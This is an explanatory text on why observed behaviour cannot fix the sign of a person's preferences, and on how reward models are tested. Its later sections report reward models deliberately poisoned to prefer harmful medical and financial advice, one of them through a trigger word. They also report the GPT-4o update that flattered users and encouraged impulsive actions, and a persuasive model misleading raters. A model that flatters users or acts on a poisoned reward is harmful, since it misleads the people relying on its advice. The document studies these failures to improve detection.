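So whenever (p, R) is compatible with a person's behaviour, (−p, −R) is too. This completes the proof, which holds for any behaviour and any biases.

Suppose Anna plays chess to win but has a blind spot for knight moves. In one position she has four moves, and a draw is impossible.

| Move | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90% | 10% |
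| Rook | 70% | 30% |
| Pawn | 40% | 60% |
| King | 10% | 90% |

Anna wants to win at chess, but she overlooks the knight move and moves the rook. Ben wants to lose. He has the same blind spot, and of the moves he notices, he always mistakenly picks the one least likely to get him what he wants, so he moves the rook too. They would play the same moves in every game, including the blunders. But a coach would help Anna by pointing out the knight move, and help Ben by suggesting that he move the king.

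In the Boltzmann model, negating the planner means changing the sign of β. If the reward R changes sign too, behaviour stays the same, because exp(β·R) = exp((−β)·(−R)). A diner who chooses soup over curry on 73% of days may prefer soup by 1 with a β of 1, or prefer curry by 1 with a β of −1. Skalse and Abate work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the standard human models, but those models already assume that people tend to choose the better option.

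Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. A planner that ignores its reward function and always produces Anna's moves would produce them whether she wanted to win, lose, or keep her pawns on white squares.

### What a wrong guess could cost

An observer who can't tell R from −R might look for a policy that does reasonably well under both. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on this for a closely related problem, in which a machine receives a reward signal that may be wrong in any way. In one of their examples, a household robot gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, where the water may have short-circuited its sensor. But if any error is possible, the signal for baking cakes could be the false one instead.

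The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose software serves a woman lunch for 100 days, and either curry is worth 1 to her and soup 0, or the reverse. If it serves curry on x days and soup on the rest, she gets x in the first case and 100 − x in the second. The best possible total is 100 in both cases, so her losses are 100 − x and x. These add up to 100, so at least one must be 50 or more, which is half the largest possible loss. In general, any policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause.

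Alternating between the dishes achieves that minimum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, where no policy does better than alternating, which loses half the attainable value either way.

This bound covers only the worst case, so acting on an inferred preference can still be worthwhile. If the observer is 95% sure that the woman prefers curry, serving it every day gives her an expected total of 95, compared with 50 for alternating. But the 95% is hard to justify, because calculating how likely her behaviour is under a given reward function means averaging over planners, which requires a probability for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this difficulty to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

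### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A short instruction to negate both parts turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), and the same instruction turns it back. This proves that, in any programming language where that instruction is short, the lengths of the two shortest programs differ by at most a small constant, however complicated the person is.

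Even a small constant could matter. In the standard version of the rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so 10 extra bits would make the reversed pair about 1,000 times less likely. But the reversed pair isn't necessarily longer. A program for Ben scores losses instead of wins and looks for the lowest score instead of the highest, which takes about as much code as a program for Anna.

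The result depends on the language used to describe the pairs, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Somebody could design a language in which the digit 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair has an extremely long description. Occam's razor would then pick the correct pair, but only because the designer already knew which one it was.

Another objection is that the argument would undermine Occam's razor everywhere, since anyone can add cancelling minus signs to a scientific theory. Physics does contain such an ambiguity. Swapping the signs of all positive and negative charges would leave the predicted electrical forces unchanged, because the force between two charges depends on their product. This is harmless because engineers would build the same machines either way. Anna's and Ben's reward functions also lead to the same predictions, but to opposite advice.

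#### Explanations that are too simple

Besides the reversed pair, Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other rivals, which they call degenerate. The table shows how all of them would explain Anna's moves.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What helping her would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To win | Picks the best move she notices | Pointing out the knight move |
| Reversed | To lose | Picks the worst move she notices, by her own standard | Suggesting the king move |
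| Indifferent | Nothing | Plays these moves regardless | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy | To play exactly the moves she plays | Does what she wants | Leaving her blunders alone |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly the moves she plays | Does the opposite of what she wants | Stopping her from playing them |

The degenerate explanations are among the simplest possible. In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that program into "she does this and wants nothing", or into either of the greedy explanations. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. This too is a theorem, provided the extra lines are short in the chosen language.

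Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out these explanations. The indifferent one takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy ones can be nearly as fast if the planner has access to the reward function's code.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture the remaining step, that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so these judgements must contain information that the behaviour doesn't.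 Finally, nobody has found a simple way to derive people's wants from their behaviour, despite a very long search.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people act by planning to get what they want, that shortest program might consist of the reasonable planner and reward function. Every degenerate pair would then contain the reasonable pair plus extra code, so Occam's razor would favour the reasonable one. The long search is weak evidence against this, since nobody has found a short program for human behaviour either. A reviewer of an earlier draft for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, called the corresponding step a strong assumption and asked for a limit on the constants, but later found the explanation of the assumption convincing.

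The conjecture could be false without affecting the problem of sign, because the theorem about the reversed pair doesn't use it.

### The same problem with unreliable annotators

Statisticians have a similar problem when they don't know the right answers or how reliable the people answering are. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating both at once, for example from several doctors' assessments of the same patients. If the method treats every doctor as worse than chance, it can reverse all the diagnoses and still fit the data equally well.

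Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The observer sees only their answers. Define each annotator's reliability θ as twice their accuracy minus 1, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Two annotators then agree with probability

(1 + θ₁·θ₂) / 2

The first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the last two 62%. From these rates the observer can recover the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and hence the square of the first annotator's reliability:

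θ₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So θ₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The data determine the size of each reliability but not its sign. If θ₁ is −0.8, the annotators are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and every inferred answer is the opposite of the one inferred when θ₁ is 0.8.

The usual solution is to assume that the annotators are better than chance on average. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that this assumption determines every annotator's reliability as long as at least three annotators do better or worse than chance. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labelling data with rough rules, makes the same assumption about the rules in one of its theoretical results. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists two alternative assumptions: that no annotator is worse than chance, or that one named annotator is not. One trustworthy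 annotator is enough because the others' reliabilities follow from how often they agree with that annotator.

If the assumption is false, the method reverses the answers. Annotators who were right 40%, 35% and 30% of the time would appear to be right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time. This could happen with raters like those misled by the persuasive model in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

Researchers can check diagnoses against later biopsies, and a few such checks would reveal whether the diagnoses were reversed. Checking an inferred preference in the same way requires an option whose value to the person is already known, and behaviour alone can't establish that value.

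### Does looking inside the person help?

The theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how a person's brain reaches a decision might still distinguish a preference from its opposite. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand than hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, which would give Bob the money, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

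Alice might call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might call because she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and has concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If an observer could inspect her decision procedure and found that it used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, they would conclude that she wanted the money.

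That conclusion depends on knowing which part of the procedure represents the cards. A programmer's variable names might reveal this, but a brain has no such names. The observer would also have to know whether a given signal in her brain stands for something good or bad. One chess program might give winning positions high scores and pick the highest. Another might give them low scores and pick the lowest, but run on a machine that stores positive numbers the way the first machine stores negative ones. The same currents would flow through both machines, so no physical measurement could show that only one of them prefers winning.

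Even a complete description of an agent may not settle what it prefers. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a second button. The agent may prefer the first button, in which case the switch overrides its preference, or the second, in which case the switch lets it act on its preference. The switch may also change which button the agent prefers.

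People may differ from such machines because some human states feel bad. If researchers could identify those states in the brain, they could plausibly use them to tell a preference from its opposite. This assumes that people want to avoid what feels bad, and people who run marathons or watch sad films sometimes seem not to.

### Can't we just ask?

A woman's statement that she prefers curry is also behaviour. The ordinary explanation is that she likes curry and wants to be honest. The reversed explanation is that she dislikes curry and wants to deceive the observer, but fails because her planner makes her tell the truth. The minus signs cancel here too, so her statement helps only if the observer assumes that people usually tell the truth about their preferences.

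People sometimes lie or misjudge themselves. A developer could train a system to discount false statements, using examples that people had labelled true or false. But as the blog post *Normative assumptions* points out, those labels are also statements by people with biases of their own.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts learning from demonstrations with interactive feedback, and lists the impossibility of robustly identifying rewards among the drawbacks of demonstrations. But feedback also leaves the sign of a preference ambiguous. A rater who prefers answer A and picks it gives the same label as one who prefers B but picks A. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that any RLHF method has to assume some model of human preferences. The usual model settles the sign by making β positive, which means assuming that raters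 are more likely to pick the answer they prefer.

### What it takes to fix the sign

The observer needs only one bit of information to choose between R and −R, and it is enough to assume that the person does better than they would by acting at random. If their behaviour gets more total reward than random behaviour under R, it gets less under −R, so only one of the two satisfies the assumption unless the totals are equal. The table lists this and four other normative assumptions, with the consequence of each being false.

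| Assumption | What it settles | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| People do better than chance at getting what they want | The sign of the whole reward function | The system works against everything the person wants |
| The person prefers a sandwich to a stab wound | The same, if one planner governs all their choices | A planner that differs elsewhere leaves other signs open |
| Considered statements are usually true | The preferences people state | The system reverses preferences that people lie about or misjudge |
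| Regret indicates a mistake | The choices people regret | Polite regret makes a good choice look bad |
| Certain details are irrelevant to what people want | Whether a change in behaviour is a bias | The system ignores or overrides a real preference |

A reader commenting on Armstrong's blog post had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. They thought this was enough to reject the reversed explanation. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a great many wrong ones remain. The reader thought a few such tests would rule out most of the harmful ones.

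Assuming that a person does better than chance overall rules out a complete reversal of their preferences, which hardly anyone would believe anyway. Partial reversals are harder to exclude. Suppose a person's life has ten areas, such as food, work and smoking, and the observer knows how much the person cares about each but not in which direction. There are 1,024 possible combinations of signs. Barring ties, the assumption rules out exactly half of them and leaves 512, because each combination has an opposite and only one of the two can satisfy it.

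Occam's razor helps once the sandwich has fixed the sign in one area. The simplest planner works the same way in the other nine, and assuming this rules out many absurd explanations. But that assumption would give the wrong answer for Sam, whose craving makes him act against his own preference in just one area. Shah and colleagues needed a similar assumption to learn people's biases from data.

The assumption that people do better than chance could also fail on a large scale. Another commenter under Armstrong's post asked what would follow if human actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A system that took the assumption literally would infer that people wanted that future.

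Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and which of their choices are mistakes, and often agree. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. *Normative assumptions* suggests that many of these concern what is irrelevant to a choice. If someone offers more for a product after hearing a random high number, nearly everyone calls it a bias. The post predicts that people would also offer more to a seller who complimented them than to one who insulted them, and describes this as partly reasonable. It describes the same difference in price as perfectly rational if the seller broadcast the exchange to the world. The shift in behaviour could be the same in all three cases, so an observer needs a view about which circumstances ought to matter to a buyer, and that view would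 vary between people and cultures.

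## Which reversals could be found before deployment?

Anna wants to win at chess and Ben wants to lose, but they play the same moves, so watching more of their games would never reveal the difference. Many other reversals are easier to find. For example, if an observer assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want, changing the order of the dishes can reveal that the woman in the canteen prefers curry.

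The table sorts the main cases by the evidence, of the kinds that would reveal the wrong sign, that is easiest to obtain. Sometimes the data already collected are enough. Otherwise people have to choose again under new conditions, or the observer needs another kind of evidence, such as questions with known answers. In the last three rows, no evidence can determine the sign without a normative assumption.

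| Case | Evidence needed | What would expose or settle the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals seem to like high prices | Same data | A positive weight on price, which is hard to believe |
| Applicants rank a place above the same place with funding | Same data | They turn down money and get nothing in return |
| More cautious people seem to gamble more | Same data | The formula gives one choice rate for two levels of caution |
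| Alice puts off her paper, then writes it | Same data, once she has finished | A rational model fits only with a lot of noise |
| The soup comes first in the queue | New conditions | Swap the dishes |
| A shopper overlooks the better peanuts | New conditions | Point them out |
| A visitor to London steps in front of a car | New conditions | Warn him about the car |
| A tenant seems to dislike balconies | New conditions | Compare flats that differ only in the balcony |
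| Workers seem to pay for danger | New conditions | Offer them a safe job at the same pay |
| Students use TikTok but wish it gone | New conditions | Offer to switch it off for the whole campus |
| A delivery van learns to avoid its destination | New conditions | Compare trips of different lengths |
| Facebook counts angry reactions as approval | Other evidence | Ask users what they want to see |
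| A rater approves of hidden failures | Other evidence | Show the rater everything that happened |
| A persuasive model misleads its raters | Other evidence | Use questions with known answers |
| A chatbot leaves out the Pell Grant | Normative assumption | Decide how to weigh a few large gains against many small losses |
| People give in to doughnuts or cigarettes | Normative assumption | Decide which of their conflicting choices counts |
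| Ben wants to lose but plays like Anna | Normative assumption | Assume that people do better than chance |

### Finding the error in the data already collected

The easiest warning to notice is a choice that the robot's model of the person rules out, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should fall back on some safe behaviour when it sees one. But the reversals in their experiments gave no such warning, because the person always chose an option that the model allowed.

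Other choices are possible under the model but hard to explain. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot estimates whether any preference it can represent explains what a person did. Most methods fix the rationality parameter, β, in advance, but this robot infers it together with the weights on the features. The overall size of the weights stays fixed, because doubling all of them and halving β would predict the same behaviour. A high β means that the weights inferred with it explain the person's behaviour well, so if β is low for every set of weights, none of them does.

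In the examples, a robot arm carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup was to the table, and how close it was to a laptop. When a person guided the arm so that the cup stayed near the table, the robot inferred the right weights with a fairly high β. In a simulated demonstration, the cup instead stayed away from the person's body, and distance from the body was not one of the three features. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The robot learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, but it avoided a confident wrong answer.

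The same idea works for corrections, when somebody pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions a push can vary in, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. Pushing the cup straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table, so the push might have a size of 1.2 when 1 would have been enough. The squares then differ by 0.44. Someone who twists the arm to keep the cup upright may also lower it a little, with a push of 5 when 1 would have lowered it as much. The squares then differ by 24, so the estimated β is about 55 times lower.

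The robot then changes its weights only to the extent that it estimates it can explain the push. In one example, a robot with a fixed β mistook attempts to keep a mug upright for a preference about the distance to the table, and its arm began to swing back and forth. The robot that estimated β mostly ignored those pushes, but it didn't learn to keep the mug upright. Bobu and colleagues also needed practice data from people whose goals they already knew to work out which values of β indicate a push the robot can't explain.

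They point out a more basic limit. A person may want something outside the robot's range of hypotheses, yet behave in a way that one of those hypotheses explains fairly well. The robot then treats the mismatch as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the range grows. The remedy is to collect more varied data until no single hypothesis can explain all of it.

The canteen example shows when a poor fit can reveal a bias. Suppose the woman's true values are 0.5 for curry, 0 for soup and −0.5 for salad, with β = 1, and the canteen offers her two dishes at a time. Soup has a head start of 0.8 over each of the other dishes, and neither of those has a head start over the other. The table gives the log-odds for each pair, and also shows the case where all three dishes stand in a line and the earlier dish in each pair gets the head start.

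| Log-odds of choosing | Only soup has a head start | The earlier dish has a head start |
|---|---|---|
| Soup over curry | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Curry over salad | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Soup over salad | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, the first two rows must add up to the third. In the middle column they do, so the model fits perfectly and wrongly ranks soup first. A bias that always favours the same option looks exactly like a liking for it. In the last column the first two rows add up to 2.1, 0.8 too much. With 1,000 choices per pair, that gap is about six standard errors, so the observer would know that something was wrong but not which sign was wrong, and the best fit would still rank soup first.

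#### Why accuracy is a weak test

Developers often test a reward model by measuring how often it matches human judgements it wasn't trained on. If those judgements contain the same bias as the training data, a reversed preference raises the score. Even if the test judgements are perfect, a reversal in a small category of cases hardly lowers the score.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 10% of the time on a reversed category that makes up 3% of the test. Its overall accuracy is

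0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 10% ≈ 92.5%

With 1,000 test pairs, a drop from 95% to 92.5% is large enough to detect, but the developer has no reason to expect 95%. Some pairs are hard, and nobody has a version of the model without the reversal to compare it with, so 92.5% looks like a good score.

Optimisation then makes the small category matter far out of proportion to its share of the test. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's possible answers contain flattery, and the reward model wrongly scores these above all the others. If the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will be flattering about 95% of the time.

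### Changing the conditions of choice

Swapping the dishes works because the order of the queue shouldn't affect what the woman wants. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, call such a condition a frame. Other examples are which option is the default and how far in advance people choose. Goldin and Reck show what an observer can learn from comparing choices across frames, even if each person makes only one choice.

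In their example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. Under an opt-in policy 40% give permission, and under an opt-out policy 65% do. So 40% share their data even when they have to act to do it, and 35% refuse even when they have to act. If the default never pushes anyone away from itself, these customers would make the same choice under either policy. They make up 75% of the total, and of this group

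40 / (40 + 35) ≈ 53%

choose to share. The other 25% follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. Overall, somewhere between 40% and 65% of customers prefer to share, and the data can't show which side has the majority.

The method assumes that the default affects choices but not preferences, that the company assigns customers to the two policies at random or in some equivalent way, and that people who make the same choice under both policies prefer that choice. Customers who ignore the default may also have different preferences from those who follow it. Goldin and Reck found this in data on workplace pensions, where employees more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the plan.

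An inferred preference can have the same sign under every frame and still be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 10 always share, 30 never do, 30 share only if sharing is the default, and 30 share only if it isn't. Then 40 share under either default, and an observer concludes that most customers prefer privacy. But the 60 whose choice depends on the default might all prefer sharing on reflection, in which case 70 of the 100 prefer sharing. This can happen only if some people react against the default.

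Tests probably vary the wrong condition more often. Goldin and Reck describe people who choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, where either can be the default. Some people pick the smaller payment whatever the default is, because the immediate money tempts them equally in both versions. An observer who varied only the default would count them as consistent and wrongly infer that they prefer less money. To find that mistake, the observer would have to vary the delay as well.

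A change in the sign of an inferred preference also doesn't show which condition to trust. Varying the walker's distance from the doughnut shop shows that the inferred preference depends on distance, but choosing between the two inferred preferences requires a normative assumption. The choice is easier for the overlooked peanuts, because the shopper knows more after someone has pointed out the second pack.

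#### Changing the human model instead

If no new experiment is possible, an observer can fit the same data under several human models and report every inferred preference whose sign changes. For example, the tenant seemed to dislike balconies because the observer ignored random label flips. The table shows what the observer infers from the same two winning rates, 63.9% and 78.2%, under different assumptions about the share of flipped labels.

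| Assumed share of flipped labels | Weight on quiet | Weight on a balcony |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| 10% | 0.72 | −0.41 |
| 15% | 0.84 | −0.28 |
| 20% (the true share) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

All four rows fit the two winning rates exactly, so fit can't determine which row is right. The weight on quiet is positive in every row, but the weight on a balcony changes sign when the assumed share reaches about 18%. The landlord therefore shouldn't change the balconies until some tenants have compared two flats that differ only in the balcony.

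This check requires only computing time, but its result depends on which models are on the list. If they all leave out the photographs that sway tenants, the weight on quiet can have the same wrong sign in every model. A long enough list could also include a version of each model with β negative, which fits equally well but reverses every sign, so the models would disagree on the sign of every weight.

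### Bringing in other evidence

#### Pairs with known answers

For some pairs of answers, a developer knows which one people would prefer on reflection. Few people want an answer that confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine or praises a business plan that would bankrupt them. Testing such pairs one category at a time finds reversals that an overall score hides.

Twenty pairs per category are enough to detect a large reversal. Suppose a category passes if the reward model gets more than half of its pairs right. A category with a true accuracy of 80% would fail about once in 400 tests, and one with a true accuracy of 20% would pass about once in 1,800. A developer could check 100 categories with 2,000 pairs. Smaller differences need much more data. Distinguishing an accuracy of 55% from one of 45%, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 270 pairs per category.

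A random test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about 30 from a category that makes up 3% of the data. If the model got only three of them right, the reversal would be obvious to anyone who scored those pairs separately.

The test works only if the known answers are right and somebody thought to check the category. It suits facts and serious dangers better than tastes, because to test a taste the developer would already have to know the preference. Knowing how a model of human behaviour tends to fail can suggest categories to check. For raters in a hurry, these might include long answers, confident mistakes, hidden errors and agreement with a user who is wrong.

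#### Judges who know more

When nobody knows the answer in advance, the developer can ask people with more time, expertise or information to rate some of the pairs again. In Lang and colleagues' example of the failed installation, a rater who saw only the log would typically prefer the hidden failure to the visible one in 17 or 18 of 20 comparisons, while a rater who knew the facts would typically prefer it in 5 or 6.

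This assumes that the extra information removes the mistake without introducing another, and that the new judges want what the original raters wanted. A security expert might find a flaw that a user missed but also mind it far more than the user would. Better information wouldn't correct the Pell Grant example either, because well-off students who know all about the grant still have no use for it. User surveys have a related problem, since a tempted user's answers may reflect the temptation.

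#### How long people take

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this to infer preferences without assuming a particular shape for the noise in people's choices. By its theorem, an option is revealed as preferred if, by every time limit, people have chosen it at least as often as the alternative.

The table gives invented figures for 1,000 of the woman's lunches.

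| Decisions made within | Soup | Curry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 40 | 60 |
| 2 seconds | 200 | 210 |
| 4 seconds | 430 | 370 |
| Any time | 574 | 426 |

She chose soup more often overall but curry more often in her quickest decisions, so the test doesn't confirm a preference for either.

The theorem treats each choice as the result of a momentary difference in value, which varies around the true difference. A larger momentary difference produces a quicker choice, though the observer doesn't need to know how much quicker. If soup were ahead at every time limit, differences above any given size would favour soup at least as often as curry, so the average difference could not favour curry.

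Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also give an example in which the usual assumption of symmetric noise reverses the inferred preference. A person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a ticket with a 1-in-20 chance of paying 20. The utility of x is x raised to the power α, and α is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. The person takes the ticket only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time, so an observer who assumes symmetric noise infers a preference for the safe payment. But the ticket's average utility is about 1.05, and the safe payment's is 1. Response times would prevent the mistake, because the fastest fifth of choices would all be for the ticket.

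However, whether this is a reversal depends on what one averages. On each occasion, a guaranteed payment of some size would be exactly as good as the ticket. Those payments average about 0.88, less than 1, so by this measure the observer was right to infer a preference for the safe payment.

More seriously, the theorem assumes the noise averages to zero. A steady bias doesn't, so the method treats it as part of the preference. If the woman grabs the first dish when she is in a hurry, soup may be ahead at every time limit, and the test would support the wrong answer. The test also can't distinguish Ben from Anna, since his moves could take exactly as long as hers.

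Response times help to predict choices. With symmetric noise, they can rank two options that a person has never compared with each other, as long as the person has compared both with a third. Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit 80% of the time and crisps over fruit 60% of the time. The method compares the response time within which 62.5% of the cake choices were made with the response time within which 83.3% of the crisps choices were made. (Each percentage is 1 divided by twice the rate at which the person chose that option over fruit.) If the time for cake is shorter, the person prefers cake to crisps.

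The 2021 version of *Time Will Tell* correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks in this way, as Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. In their own tests on two sets of choices between gambles, the method correctly predicted 76% of new choices in the first set and 72% in the second, while no standard method got above 60% on the first or 59% on the second. These results are good evidence that response times reveal how strongly people lean towards an option, but they aren't evidence about reversals, because a bias that affects both old and new choices would make the inferred preference wrong even when the predictions were right.

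The method needs the same person to face the same choice many times, which is rare in RLHF data. *Who Likes It More* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the method to the preferences of groups in surveys, and also uses response times to estimate systematic bias in the answers.

### What audits of reward models have found

Deliberate tampering provides the clearest recent demonstration that a standard test can miss a reversal. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with two leading public reward models that their makers had trained on 26 million pairs of answers. They trained each model further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with harmful advice labelled as better than sound advice. For comparison, they also trained a version on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer labelled as better.

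The table shows how often one of the two models then gave the harmful answer a higher score.

| Test pairs | Original | After politeness training | After harmful medical training | After harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Relationship advice | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight kinds of advice | 0% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |

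The reversal spread to kinds of advice that the extra training did not cover. Yet the model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test from 2025, fell only from 83.8% to 78.5% after the medical training and to 79.0% after the financial training. Both scores were still higher than the other reward model's score before any tampering, which was 77.9%.

RewardBench 2 does report results by category, but its safety score didn't reveal the reversal either. It fell from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8% for the two tampered models, although they preferred harmful advice almost every time. The test pairs evidently contained few of the choices that had reversed. Results also varied widely across the open-ended questions. After the financial training, the model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of pairs for a question about a husband, but in only 3% for one about historical figures.

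Audits of untampered reward models find reversals too, but in narrower categories. In the best example, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored agreement with a mistaken user above correction on 30–40% of prompts. A developer who averaged over all the prompts could miss this, because corrections scored higher on most of them.

Small changes of wording can also flip a reward model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the question of when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The model preferred the correct date, 2 August 1776, until the researchers added a warning to that answer and a reassurance to the wrong one. Paraphrasing both answers could have the same effect. In a third test, a trigger word in the prompt reversed the preference, but only because somebody had poisoned the training data. The first two tests need no tampering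 with the training data, but they don't show whether the weakness came from a wrong model of human behaviour or from how the network learned.

#### Looking inside the network

Puri and Prakash also looked for signs of the reversal inside the network. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and scores the answer higher the more closely the arrow points in a certain direction. In the original model, the arrows for sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart. The harmful medical training reduced the angle to 3.5°, but the politeness training reduced it almost as much, to about 4°, without reversing the preference. So the smaller angle showed that the model had been given narrow extra training, but not whether its preference had reversed.

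A second change did distinguish the reversed models. Their arrows for harmful answers pointed closer to the high-scoring direction than their arrows for sound answers did. But this is almost the same as observing that harmful answers get higher scores. The researchers also had to know which answers were harmful to see it, and anyone with those labels could have compared the scores directly.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier trained on these features recognised inputs whose altered wording had flipped the preference much better than one trained on the raw activity. Suppressing or correcting the features restored many of the right preferences without retraining the reward model.

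The classifier learns from examples in which researchers know that a preference has flipped, and it detects departures from how the model normally works. If biased raters had taught the model the reversed preference from the start, that preference would be part of how the model normally works, and the classifier might find nothing unusual.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI ran many tests on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and still released a model that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

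The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on whether ChatGPT users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' clicks sometimes favoured more agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some staff who tried the model by hand were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report flattery. OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for flattery, although its researchers were studying related problems.

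The company had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test could not have corrected the mistake, because it relied on the same model of human behaviour as the new reward, in which users approve of answers that are good for them. When that assumption fails, a more flattering chatbot would be expected to get more approval in the test. Staff trials were the only check in OpenAI's account that used a different kind of evidence and raised a concern.

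A small set of pairs with known answers, such as honest criticism of a bad plan paired with praise for it, might have made that concern harder to dismiss. OpenAI's account doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the combined reward would have scored the praise higher in most such pairs, or only gave too much weight to agreeableness. In the second case, 20 pairs might not have been enough to reveal the problem.

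The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Wide use had exposed within days a problem that the tests had missed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

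Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer for early testing of new versions.

Early testing by volunteers will help only if it collects something other than immediate approval. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Since collecting a thumbs-up after each answer would only repeat the original test, volunteers could instead report after a few weeks whether the model's advice had served them well.
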